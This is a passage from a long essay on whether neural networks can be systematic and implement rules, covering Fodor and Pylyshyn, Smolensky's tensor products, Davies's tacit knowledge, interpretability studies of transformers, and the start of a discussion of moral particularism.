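An obvious repair is to build the role into the unit, which gives {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. Geoffrey Hinton and others had suggested something of this kind. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that it fails for slightly longer thoughts. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would activate the units John-subject, loves, Mary-object, Bill-subject, hates and Sally-object. The same six units would represent the belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally, since nothing records which subject goes with which verb.

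More specific units, such as one for "John as the lover of Mary", would solve this case. But the network would then need about as many basic units as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are roughly as many grammatical twenty-word sentences as seconds in the history of the universe.

The repair does not explain systematicity even for short sentences. John-subject and John-object are two separate units, no more closely related than either is to a unit for "has a handle", so a network could have one and lack the other. An engineer could add the missing unit, but Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why all naturally occurring minds have both.

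Rumelhart and McClelland's triples were a repair of this type, with each unit representing a sound together with its neighbours. They failed in much the same way, because they could not distinguish "albal" from "albalbal", which contains the same triples.

### Rules that nobody has to write down

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that Rumelhart and McClelland had attacked the wrong target, stored rules. They complained that defenders of networks everywhere assumed a classical system must contain explicit rules, and they called this "simply untrue".

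A classical computer cannot have all its rules written down, for the reason Lewis Carroll's Tortoise illustrates, so some must be wired in. A designer can wire in the entire program, as long as the machine never needs to inspect or change it. The machine then contains no statement of any rule it follows, but it must still explicitly contain the symbols it works on. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the example of a program that parses sentences. It has to represent the structure of each sentence it parses, but it need not contain a written grammar.

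The same reasoning applies to verbs. A classical past-tense machine might contain no statement of the rule "stem + ed", just as the old adding machine contains no statement of the rule for carrying. But it would still have to represent "walk" as a unit and "walked" as that unit with something added, and do the same for any stem.

Rumelhart and McClelland had shown that a system can learn past tenses without a stored rule. If classical systems can also do without stored rules, this result doesn't separate the two camps. They differ in whether their systems represent stems and endings as parts and operate on them as parts. Rumelhart and McClelland's network does not, which is why it could copy some stems and mangle others. Pinker and Prince's objection about variables therefore matters more to the dispute than the one about where the rule is stored, which had received most of the attention.

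Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a mental process with only implicit rules would be compatible with both symbolic and network theories, but a process that used explicit rules would count against networks, because a network without structured symbols cannot represent a rule explicitly. They suggested looking for explicit rules in language learning.

Rumelhart hoped to explain regular and exceptional behaviour by a single underlying process. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that everyone already believes in such a process at the level of neurons. They thought the interesting claim was that regular and exceptional behaviour don't differ at the level of representations either, and they regarded this as an open empirical question. On the past tense, they judged that Pinker and Prince had "by quite a lot, the best of this argument".

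Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, disputed most of Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper but agreed that the distinction between explicit and implicit rules does not decide between the camps. They also rejected structured representation as a way to decide, because network builders had been trying to represent structure since at least 1981.

### Doubts about whether thought is systematic

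Fodor and Pylyshyn considered systematicity beyond reasonable doubt in language, but were only "prepared to bet" on it in animals. They wagered that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

Some critics have denied that thought is systematic, and others have said they do not understand what the claim means. McLaughlin replied by trying to define it more exactly. The critics have a point, because "John loves Mary" is a convenient example in which both nouns refer to people. Swapping the nouns in "the cup holds the coffee" gives "the coffee holds the cup", and it is not obvious whether a person who reads this has a new thought or just recognizes a grammatical string of words. One could restrict the claim to parts of the same type, but if "same type" means "can trade places",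 the claim is true by definition.

Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that nobody knows exactly how systematic languages are. For example, understanding "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help much in understanding the idiom "kicked the bucket". But a modest version of their claim seems safe. For a very wide range of ordinary thoughts, people who can think that A did something to B can also think that B did it to A, and this still needs explaining.

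### Smolensky's finer level

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the computer scientist Paul Smolensky took a position between the two camps. He held that a network's units stand for features finer than the concepts we have words for. At this lower level, the network satisfies many numerical constraints at once. The constraints are soft, meaning that others can outweigh any one of them. At a higher level, the result may look like hard rules applied one after another, but actual behaviour will often depart from those rules because the network does not use them.

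Smolensky gives rules a larger role than Rumelhart and McClelland did, because in his account they describe what the system can do under ideal conditions. He also acknowledged that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough power for high-level thinking.

He expected a concept's representation to vary with context, so the pattern for coffee in one setting would differ from the pattern for coffee in another. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stood for a slightly different relation in each sentence, the conclusion would not follow. It would not be enough for the relations to be similar in that both are transitive (if a transitive relation holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C). "Furrier than" is also transitive, but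 the fact that rabbits are furrier than Ferraris implies nothing about speed.

That is a good argument against letting meanings change, but it doesn't show that the patterns must be identical. A network could use slightly different patterns for "slower than" without the differences affecting its inferences. Chalmers even saw such variation as useful, because a pattern for John that changes with his role in the sentence lets the network distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

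### Binding names to roles with numbers

Smolensky gave a precise method for this in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 2) and the pattern for Mary is (3, 1). Simply adding them gives (4, 3) in either order, so the sum doesn't record who has which role.

The method gives each role a pattern too, say (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved. To bind a name to a role, the network multiplies each number in the name's pattern by each number in the role's pattern. Four units hold the four products, and the whole thought is the sum of its bindings. (A fuller version would treat the verb in the same way.)

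| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **John loves Mary** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mary as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| John as loved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mary loves John** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and the names can be recovered from them. To find the lover in "John loves Mary", we multiply the values of units 1 and 2 by the corresponding numbers in the lover role's pattern and add the results, which gives 4 − 2 = 2. Doing the same with units 3 and 4 gives 3 + 1 = 4. Halving both sums gives (1, 2), which is John's pattern. The recovery is exact here because the two role patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results gives zero. In symbols, the pattern for a thought is Σₖ fₖ ⊗ rₖ, where fₖ is the pattern of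 each name, rₖ is the pattern of its role and ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first pattern by every number in the second.

Any name that can fill one role can fill the other by the same operation, so the method seems to explain systematicity. It also seems to differ from the tape machine, where the symbol "A" is physically present whenever "A and B" is written on the tape. The pattern (1, 2) does not appear in the row for "John loves Mary" and has to be calculated.

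In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin turned this difference into an objection. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, they stipulated that something is a classical constituent of an expression only if it is present whenever the expression is. John's pattern does not meet this condition. They argued that what is not present cannot cause anything, so it cannot explain how the mind gets from one thought to another.

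They also held that systematicity should follow from a network's architecture, because it seems to be a law about minds. One systematic network would not be enough, since one can just as easily build a network that binds John only to the role of lover. Hadley disputed this appeal to necessity and doubted that any existing network would meet the requirement if Smolensky's did not.

The demand is too strong, because classical machines would fail it too. A classical machine can use structured symbols and still have a grammar that allows "John" before the verb but forbids it afterwards. Such a grammar would be odd and wasteful, but the lopsided network is odd too. Both theories need a further explanation of why real minds don't turn out that way.

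### Chalmers on the missing exception

Chalmers found a flaw in the form of the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn first showed that a network with one unit per concept has no structured thoughts, and then said that spreading each concept over many units makes no difference. But those two cases cover all networks, including those that implement a classical computer, which everyone agrees can have structured thoughts. As it stands, the argument implies that they can't. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to exempt these networks but gave no reason for doing so.

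The argument's weak point is its step from representations in one unit to representations spread across many. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a distributed representation can lack structure, but they needed to show that every non-classical one must. Chalmers considered another reading that avoids this flaw, but on that reading the argument assumes the very point in dispute, that only classical constituents can provide structure.

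Chalmers backed this up with an experiment. One network compressed whole sentences into patterns of activity, and a second learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive counterpart, roughly from "John loves Michael" to "Michael is loved by John". It did so in one pass, without first extracting the individual words, and it also worked on sentences it had not been trained on. The experiment used few names and verbs, and a single kind of transformation is much narrower than thought in general. Still, it answers part of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection by showing that information about who did what can guide a network's processing even when the words are not present as separate pieces.

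The dispute continued. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, argued that Smolensky's method explains systematicity without implementing a classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* held instead that the 1988 argument fails but that the counterexamples do not refute its conclusion. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still maintained that Smolensky's solution did not work. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major defender of the classical view had conceded in print that networks had met the challenge.

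### "Jump twice" and later experiments

The argument had relied mostly on examples that everyone could agree on. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity experimentally. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the test commands were a random sample of all commands, the best overall network got 99.8% right. In another test, the training set contained "jump" only by itself, while other verbs appeared in many combinations. A person who understands "walk twice" and learns what "jump" means can understand "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the new commands with "jump" right.

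Thirty years on, this was the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted, but it did not last. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small artificial languages. The meanings of the made-up words changed from one language to the next, so memorizing them was useless, and the network had to work out each language from a few examples and then combine its words in new ways. After this training it made almost no errors on the "jump" test, but it still failed on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any it had seen in training.

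They also gave people a similar task, with invented words that stood for coloured circles and for ways of arranging them. Participants gave the strictly systematic answer about 81% of the time, and many of their errors followed simple patterns, such as translating one word into one circle. The network could also imitate these errors. A theory of human thought has to explain them, and a theory that treats the mind as a perfect symbol machine would need something extra to do so. The errors do not refute the claim that thought is systematic, since a person may have an ability and use it badly.

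The 2023 network had no special parts for handling symbols. Its training made the difference, which suggests that minds could become systematic through practice. Fodor and Pylyshyn had written that classical architecture was the only known mechanism that could produce pervasive systematicity. Practice at recombining familiar words can also produce it, at least within the range that the practice covers. The experiment does not show whether children become systematic in this way.

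Work from 2025 points in the same direction, with exceptions. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug found that ordinary networks learned to handle new combinations of familiar components if the networks and their training sets were large enough and training covered enough of the possible combinations. In the networks that succeeded, a linear calculation could recover a task's components from the units' activity, much as one can recover John from the four numbers in the table.

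Language models trained on a statement that runs from A to B often cannot answer the question that runs from B to A. Wang and Sun, in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), proposed that this failure comes from how transformers bind concepts together. The models can read and write both sentences, so they can form the second thought, but they cannot reliably use the fact they learned in the other direction. This is closer to the uneven inference that Fodor and Pylyshyn said no mind would show.

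### Whether the network merely implements

Good scores on new combinations are evidence against the view that networks cannot be systematic. They do not resolve the other half of the dilemma, because a defender of the classical view can say that the successful network has come to implement a symbol system. Checking this requires examining the network's internal workings.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer on short programs that set some variables to numbers and others to the values of earlier variables, so finding an answer could mean following a chain of up to four steps. The network began by guessing, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chains. By changing the network's internal activity and observing the effect on its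 answers, the researchers found that it used this activity like a memory with addresses, and moved values from one place to another.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly claim this network as an implementation of a classical architecture. It stores values in distinct places and retrieves whatever is there, much as an ordinary computer does with variables. But the task was a small programming language, so a classical solution was unsurprising, and the result is weak evidence about how a network handles sentences about who loves whom or the past tense of verbs.

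Gemma Boleda, in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025), argued that large language models combine the two traditions. Boleda reviewed research on the inner workings of these models and concluded that they encode much of their grammatical knowledge in a nearly discrete way, and that they shift between symbol-like and distributed processing as the task requires. If that is right, the dilemma leaves out a possibility. A network may have structured representations that are good enough to explain most of its systematic behaviour without carrying out any classical program exactly. This is roughly what Smolensky had proposed in 1988. (How exact the match must be before a network counts as implementing a particular rule is a further problem.)

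Even where a network does implement a classical system, calling it "merely" an implementation needs defending. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared the study of implementation to biochemistry, which is respectable but not psychology. Chater and Oaksford accepted that networks are a theory of implementation but denied that this makes them irrelevant. A program can add two numbers correctly by repeatedly taking one from the second and adding one to the first, but it needs a million steps to add a million and a million, which most people can do in under a second. Neurons are too slow to carry out that many steps in that time, so their speed rules out some theories of how people think.

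They gave another example from Hinton. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions automatically becomes more likely to infer that gorillas do too, because its patterns for the two animals overlap. A classical system needs an additional rule to draw this conclusion. In the network, the conclusion comes from how the facts are stored, so a description of only the symbols would leave it out. Similarly, if a network implemented "stem + ed" almost perfectly, the rule would explain "walked", but explaining why the network sometimes produces "membled" would require the weights and the training verbs.

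## When a network can be said to implement a rule

Pinker and Prince accepted that a network could carry out a rule without stating it. They also accepted that a network might behave in much the same way without having the rule in any sense, so they had to explain how to tell the two cases apart. They started from three views about how networks relate to theories of rules and symbols.

On the implementational view, networks are the machinery that carries out rules. One network might look up a word in memory and another might attach an ending, passing results along in the order the rule prescribes. On the eliminative view, rules play no part in the explanation and are, at most, a rough summary of what the network does. Supporters of the revisionist view keep symbols but expect the study of networks to change which symbols and operations theorists accept. Pinker and Prince classed Rumelhart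 and McClelland as eliminative.

These views lead to different expectations about what is inside a network. If it implements a set of rules, we should be able to match its states to the steps of the rules. We should also see the corresponding parts appear one by one as it learns, and damage should sometimes remove one part and spare the others. On the eliminative view there is no such match, and the network's answers may also differ from the rule's in special cases. A program and a description of the circuits are both exact descriptions of a computer, at different levels, and Pinker and Prince pointed out that nobody calls the program an approximation.

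If implementing a rule means always producing the output it specifies, Rumelhart and McClelland's network does not implement "stem + ed", because it got about a quarter of new regular verbs wrong. People make slips too, so this standard might imply that nobody implements the rule. We can reasonably discount errors caused by tiredness or a calculator's failing battery, but the network produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail" because of what it had learned.

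A linguist's grammar is a competence theory: it describes the structure of a solution without specifying the step-by-step process. In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark (1990) contrasted two ways such a theory could be true of a network. On the "Newtonian" account, which Clark attributes to Smolensky, the theory describes an idealized part of the network's behaviour, but the network has no knowledge of the theory, explicit or tacit. The name refers to Newton's physics, which works well for everyday objects although their particles obey quantum mechanics. On the "rogue" account, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the theory. The dual-mechanism account of the past tense fits the rogue pattern because it has a rule for regular verbs alongside an associative memory.

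### A network that copies its input

Pinker and Prince's simplest example of a network that implements a rule is a pattern associator with one input unit and one output unit for each feature. The connection between the two units for the same feature has a weight of 1, and all other connections have a weight of 0, so the network reproduces any input pattern unchanged. No part of the network reads a rule or supervises the copying, but Pinker and Prince thought it was legitimate, and even enlightening, to describe the network as a rule operating on symbols. It implements the rule "copy the input" in the same sense that an adding machine implements the rule for carrying.

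For less obvious cases, they proposed deciding whether a network implements a rule by asking what motivates its structure. In a truly eliminative model, the rule-like behaviour follows from assumptions about units and connections that a modeller would have reason to make anyway. In a network that implements a rule, some of the structure cannot be explained at the level of units and makes sense only to someone who knows the rule.

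Suppose a modeller sets the past-tense network to copy its input before training begins. This would help, because regular verbs keep their stems, and Pinker and Prince estimated that perhaps more than 95% of verbs would then need few changes. But a modeller who considered only the units would treat all the connections alike, for example by setting every weight to zero or to a random value. Two units may both stand for "voiceless", but only the modeller uses those labels, and the connection between the units is otherwise like any other. Pinker and Prince called the copying wiring "a fingerprint of the macro-theory", meaning the theory of rules.

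The 1986 network had assumptions from linguistics built into it. When Rumelhart and McClelland blurred their code, they varied the features of the neighbouring sounds and always kept the feature of the middle one. This choice fits the views of linguists, who treat individual sounds as the basic units and find that sounds mostly affect the sounds next to them, but networks don't require it. The decision to compute the past tense from the sound of the stem also comes from linguistics. A modeller could have represented verbs only by their meanings, and then "hit" and "strike" would have tended to change in the same way.

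This criterion is better at explaining where a network's structure came from than at determining what the network does. Two networks with identical weights work in exactly the same way, even if a designer set the weights of one and training set the weights of the other. Prasada and Pinker trained a copy of the 1986 network to repeat verbs, and it came close to implementing the copying rule, though nobody had wired the rule in.

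Pinker and Prince argued that if the designer has not supplied the structure, the training examples must supply it, and that Rumelhart and McClelland had arranged an unrealistic set of examples. This is a fair complaint about how much credit the network deserves, but it does not help to decide whether a trained network has ended up with a rule.

### What the encoding supplied

Lachter and Bever (1988) made a related charge in the same volume of *Cognition*, in *The relation between linguistic structure and associative theories of language learning*. They argued that some network models of language had representations based on linguistic rules built into them, while others contained arbitrary devices that made them mimic the effects of rules. They thought networks were better suited to describing how associations form between structures represented by something else.

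Lachter and Bever were right that hand-picked features helped the past-tense network, but the encoding did not contain the rule. With all its weights at zero, the network had no tendency to add "-ed" to anything, and the same encoding would have worked equally well for a language that marked the past with a different ending. Their criticism is stronger against Rumelhart and McClelland's claim that the child faces no problem of working out the right generalization, because Rumelhart and McClelland had already solved part of that problem by choosing the features.

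Research on reading aloud offers a useful comparison, because it tests whether a model can pronounce an invented word, much as Berko tested whether a child could inflect one. In 1989, Seidenberg and McClelland described a reading network that encoded words in overlapping triples and did badly on invented words. Four years later, Plaut and McClelland built one that did well after training on essentially the same vocabulary. They used a separate unit for each letter or letter group and each sound in each position, and they added connections that let the network settle into stable patterns.

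Plaut and McClelland attributed the network's success to the extra connections. Andrews, in *What connectionist models can (and cannot) tell us*, replied that the new encoding might account for all of it, because it divided words into the same parts that rule-based models use. Andrews conceded that nobody had yet compared encodings while keeping everything else the same, so we cannot tell how much the encoding contributed. But the example shows why success on new items alone is poor evidence that a network learned the relevant parts on its own.

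### When many rules fit

The philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule correctly describes it. A rule guides behaviour only if it helps cause it, and Quine held that this happens only when the person knows the rule and can state it. A falling stone therefore fits the formula for its fall, while a recipe guides a cook. The rules of grammar do not guide most speakers, because most speakers cannot state them.

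Noam Chomsky and other linguists wanted rules that could guide speakers who cannot state them. Quine objected that different sets of rules can yield the same sentences. If the speaker cannot tell us which set is right, what makes one set guide the speaker while the others merely fit what the speaker says?

For example, a grammar that lists three pronunciations of "-ed" produces the same past tense for every verb as Pinker and Prince's grammar, which has a single ending and general rules of pronunciation. No list of past tenses is therefore evidence for one grammar over the other.

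Saul Kripke made the problem more general in 1982. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57. All their sums so far fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Any finite record of behaviour fits infinitely many such rules. Likewise, a speaker's past tenses fit both "add -ed" and "add -ed unless the verb has more than thirty sounds".

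Looking inside the system partly answers Kripke. If a machine has no part that responds to the length of a verb, nothing in it would make it treat verbs of more than thirty sounds differently. Kripke replied that real machines wear out and break. Before we can read a rule off a machine, we have to decide which of its behaviour counts as a malfunction, and that seems to require already knowing which rule it is supposed to follow. This deep puzzle about meaning applies to people and pocket calculators as much as to neural networks, so it gives no special reason to deny that networks have rules.

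Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, was dismissive of arguments of this type. He held that a claim about someone's rules is a legitimate scientific claim as long as it would be true under some conditions and false under others, even if nobody yet knows how to test it. He compared two theories that both correctly predict how long people take to respond. One calculates the times from an equation, and the other derives them from the number of operations the mind has to perform. Psychologists would prefer the second, because it explains the times by the process that produces the response.

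Pylyshyn also pointed out that people who attribute rules to a mind may be making one of three claims. The weakest is that the rules, taken together, predict its behaviour. The second is that each rule corresponds to something in the mind, so that a mind with 30 rules would differ physically from one with 40 that gave the same results. If so, it might be possible to add or remove one rule at a time, as we can with traffic rules. The strongest is that the symbols within each rule also correspond to something in the mind, and Pylyshyn called a rule explicit only in that case. Most arguments about networks concern the second claim, that something in the network corresponds to each rule, whether or not it looks like a sentence.

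### One cause for many answers

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a definition of what a system must have inside it to implement a rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains this as a form of tacit knowledge, which is more than conforming to a rule and less than storing it. A rule covers a set of steps from inputs to outputs, such as "walk" to "walked" and "kick" to "kicked". A system tacitly knows the rule if a single component or state inside it is a cause of all those steps. Davies called this causal systematicity.

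Imagine two machines that each give the correct past tenses of four verbs. One is a look-up table with four separate entries. The other copies any verb and adds an ending, which it keeps in one place. Now an engineer makes one change to each machine, editing the table's entry for "walk" so that it ends in "-en" and changing the other machine's ending from "-ed" to "-en".

| Verb | Both machines before the change | Look-up table after the change | Machine with a shared ending after the change |
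|---|---|---|---|
| walk | walked | walken | walken |
| kick | kicked | kicked | kicken |
| jump | jumped | jumped | jumpen |
| pass | passed | passed | passen |

The machines behaved identically before the change, but only the one with a shared ending tacitly knows a rule in Davies's sense. Testing them on a new verb such as "rick" would also have distinguished them, since the table has no entry for it. But someone could add entries for "rick" and any other verb the tester might think of, whereas a change inside the machine reveals the difference however many entries the table has.

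The definition also gives an answer to Quine. If speakers use one general rule to pronounce both "walked" and "hawks", damage to the mechanism for that rule should affect past tenses and plurals together. If they use separate rules for past tenses and plurals, damage could affect one and spare the other. A system may also have several narrow rules where we expected a broad one. A machine with one mechanism for "walk" and "kick" and another for "jump" and "pass" would have two rules, even though it added the same ending to all four verbs.

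Rumelhart and McClelland's small demonstration network meets Davies's main condition when trained on the rule of 78 without exceptions. Nine of its 18 patterns contain an 8, which should become a 7. In all nine, output unit 7 comes on because of the same connection from input unit 8, which has a weight of about +51. If we set that weight to zero, output unit 7 will come on only about half the time for those nine patterns, and the other nine, which contain a 7, will be unaffected. The weight is therefore the common cause that Davies requires, even though nobody stored the rule in it.

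### Why Davies doubted that networks qualify

Davies also required that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do, and that the inputs a rule covers share a property that triggers the common cause. In the small network, the shared property is that input unit 8 is on.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations could not meet the shared-property condition. If, as Smolensky held, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" activate different patterns for coffee, those patterns may share nothing that could guarantee they are processed the same way. According to Budding, Davies concluded that without the shared property there is no common cause, and so no tacit knowledge.

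Two patterns can differ and still overlap, so a difference between them doesn't rule out a shared cause. In the 1986 network, a verb's last sound influences the ending most, but the other sounds also have some influence. The cause of the ending is therefore partly shared across verbs, and the network has something between a rule and a list. Davies's definition is hard to apply here because it seems to require a yes-or-no answer.

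In 1998 Schröder objected that the definition groups distributed networks with look-up tables, since neither would have the required common cause. This is a strange result, because a look-up table stores its entries separately and a distributed network does not. Schröder proposed a modified definition, connected with the idea that one physical structure can underlie several abilities.

Loosening the definition so that all 211,600 of the 1986 network's weights count as the common cause creates a different problem, because those weights produce "sang" as well as "walked". The network would then have one rule for the whole past tense and none specifically for regular verbs. The claim that it knows "stem + ed" is meaningful only if the shared cause helps produce regular past tenses and has little role in the others.

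### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that large language models can satisfy a weaker version of Davies's shared-property condition. These models turn each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Inputs about the same thing therefore start out with similar, though not necessarily identical, lists and may go through the same processing.

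In a 2022 study, Meng and colleagues tried to find where language models store facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it gave the wrong answer, then restored parts of the original activity to see which brought back the right answer. The most important parts were in certain middle layers. They then changed the weights there so that the model would place the tower in Rome. The edited model also gave the new location when they reworded the prompt, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same.

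We would expect this result if one internal state were a common cause of the model's answers about where the tower is. A model that had memorized each sentence separately should have changed its answer to one prompt and kept its old answers to the others. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, because some edits failed to carry over to reworded prompts and some affected unrelated facts.

The argument still has two problems. First, similarity between inputs does little to support it, because Rumelhart and McClelland's encoding also gave similar verbs similar patterns, and their network still did not treat all regular verbs alike. The argument therefore depends mostly on the edits. Second, a fact about one tower is much narrower than a rule. The prompts about the Eiffel Tower all have the same answer, while "stem + ed" yields a different answer for every verb, so a model could have a separate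 state for each of a million facts and still have no general rule.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Researchers have since worked out the entire calculation in some small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right and the remaining sums wrong, much as a look-up table would. After thousands more rounds of training on the same sums, it got the rest right too.

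The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a whole number k, let wₖ = 2πk/113. The network represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wₖa, and does the same for b. It then adds the two angles using the formula

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and a similar formula for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

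The cosine of zero is 1, its highest value, so the correct answer gets the highest score. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number up would score 0.998, a difference too small to be reliable. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

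Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. The network failed without the five components, but with only those five it did better on new sums than it had with the whole calculation intact. They also found that this mechanism had been forming for thousands of training rounds while the network was still doing badly on new sums, so a test of its answers during that time would have suggested that it was only memorizing.

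The method is very different from a person's, who would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network conforms to that rule but implements another. Pinker and Prince had made a similar point about honeycombs when they complained that people confuse having no rule with having a different rule from the one we first thought of.

Similar networks can learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of sum, this time wrapping around after 59 hours. Some networks added the angles, the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the clock. Others used a method it calls the pizza, which adds the two points on the circle as one would add two arrows that start at its centre. The direction of the combined arrow identifies the answer, but its length depends on how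 far apart the two points are. If they are almost opposite each other, the arrow nearly vanishes, and the network has to rely on its other values of k.

Which method a network learned depended on details of its design, and some networks used more complicated mixtures. The clock and the pizza give the same answers, so checking only which sums were correct would not distinguish them. They differ in their internal computations and in how strongly the network favours the correct answer when the two numbers are far apart. Quine had asked what could make one of two equivalent sets of rules the real one, and for these networks researchers found a clear answer in the internal computations.

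These were tiny networks doing arithmetic, where mathematicians already knew the formulas. Language models are much harder to analyze, but researchers have found some similar mechanisms in them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models short sequences in which the third word repeated either the first or the second, and had them continue the pattern with new words. They identified three groups of components that work in stages. The first converts each word, whatever it is, into something like "first item" or "second item". The second predicts which of these should come next, and the third retrieves the corresponding word.

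That is a good approximation to having variables, which Pinker and Prince said the 1986 network lacked. The researchers' evidence came from transferring internal activity from one sequence to another and measuring the effect on the model's prediction. The finding concerns components that contribute to an answer, and other parts of the model may contribute too. It is at least as consistent with Boleda's view that language models combine symbol-like processing with other kinds of processing as with the claim that they exactly implement a symbolic program.

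A model can also state one rule while using another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the model estimated the total, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Quine held that a rule guides people only if they can state it, but a language model's ability to state a rule is poor evidence that the rule produced its answer.

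### Decoding and intervening

Much research on the inside of networks uses decoding. A researcher records a network's internal activity on many inputs and trains a second, simpler program to predict some property of the input from that activity. If the program succeeds, information about that property is present in the network, but the network may not use it.

A past-tense network could have an extra unit that is active for regular verbs, inactive for irregular ones, and has no outgoing connections. A decoder could use this unit to classify every verb correctly as regular or irregular, yet removing the unit would not change any past tense the network produces. Real networks can also contain unused information, because information about the input often persists in their activity whether or not any later computation depends on it.

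Changing an internal state can show that the state is a cause of the network's answers, which decoding can't show. If the change alters one answer, the state affects that answer. If it alters all the answers a rule covers, in the way we would expect from the rule, and leaves other answers unchanged, the state is a good candidate for Davies's common cause. The evidence still covers only the cases the researchers tried, so it doesn't rule out Kripke's strange rules, but they become less plausible as researchers understand more of the mechanism.

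Interventions can mislead too. Budding describes a 2023 study in which Hase and colleagues repeated the work on editing facts and found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits to the place where the fact seemed to be. A successful edit therefore shows that a change in one place can control the answer, but it does not show that the model normally keeps the fact there. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because networks often have several parts that do similar work, and when one is removed another may take over.

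## Moral principles, particularism and Guarini's small networks

Researchers who look for a rule inside a past-tense network know what form the rule takes, but moral philosophers disagree about the form of a moral principle. Particularists doubt that good judgment needs principles at all. In 1999 one particularist, Jonathan Dancy, suggested that neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without principles. Marcello Guarini, the philosopher who had defended Smolensky's tensor products, later built small networks to test this suggestion.

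### What "killing is wrong" could mean

As a strict rule, "killing is wrong" means that every killing is wrong. If Jill killed Jack, it follows that she acted wrongly, whatever the other facts of the case.

Most people think that killing in self-defence can be permissible, so they might change the rule to "killing is wrong, except in self-defence or in a just war". The past-tense rule, "add -ed, except to these 180 verbs", has the same form. But the list of irregular verbs is short enough to print, while nobody has produced an agreed list of exceptions for killing, and that list may be endless.

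Under a more modest, contributory principle, killing counts against an action, but something else, such as self-defence, may count more strongly in its favour. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini distinguishes two versions. On the strong version, killing always counts against an action by the same amount, so one reaches a verdict by adding up the reasons for and against. On the weak version, killing always counts against an action, but the amount can vary. Many people think that a bank robber who plans in detail how to kill the tellers does something worse than one who kills without planning. In a defensive war, planning how to kill within the laws of war may make the killing less bad, by keeping it under control. The weak version allows both judgments, since killing counts against the action in both cases, though planning changes by how much.

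### Reasons that change sides

Dancy rejects moral principles of every kind. Marrone's critical discussion, *A particularistic moral mind* (2021), summarises his position as the view that there are no general moral principles, that acting morally is not a matter of applying principles to cases, and that a moral person is not someone who has principles. Dancy still thinks that moral questions have right answers. Guarini's *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) describes the dispute between particularists such as Dancy and their opponents, the generalists, as being about how to understand moral reasoning, not about which actions are wrong.

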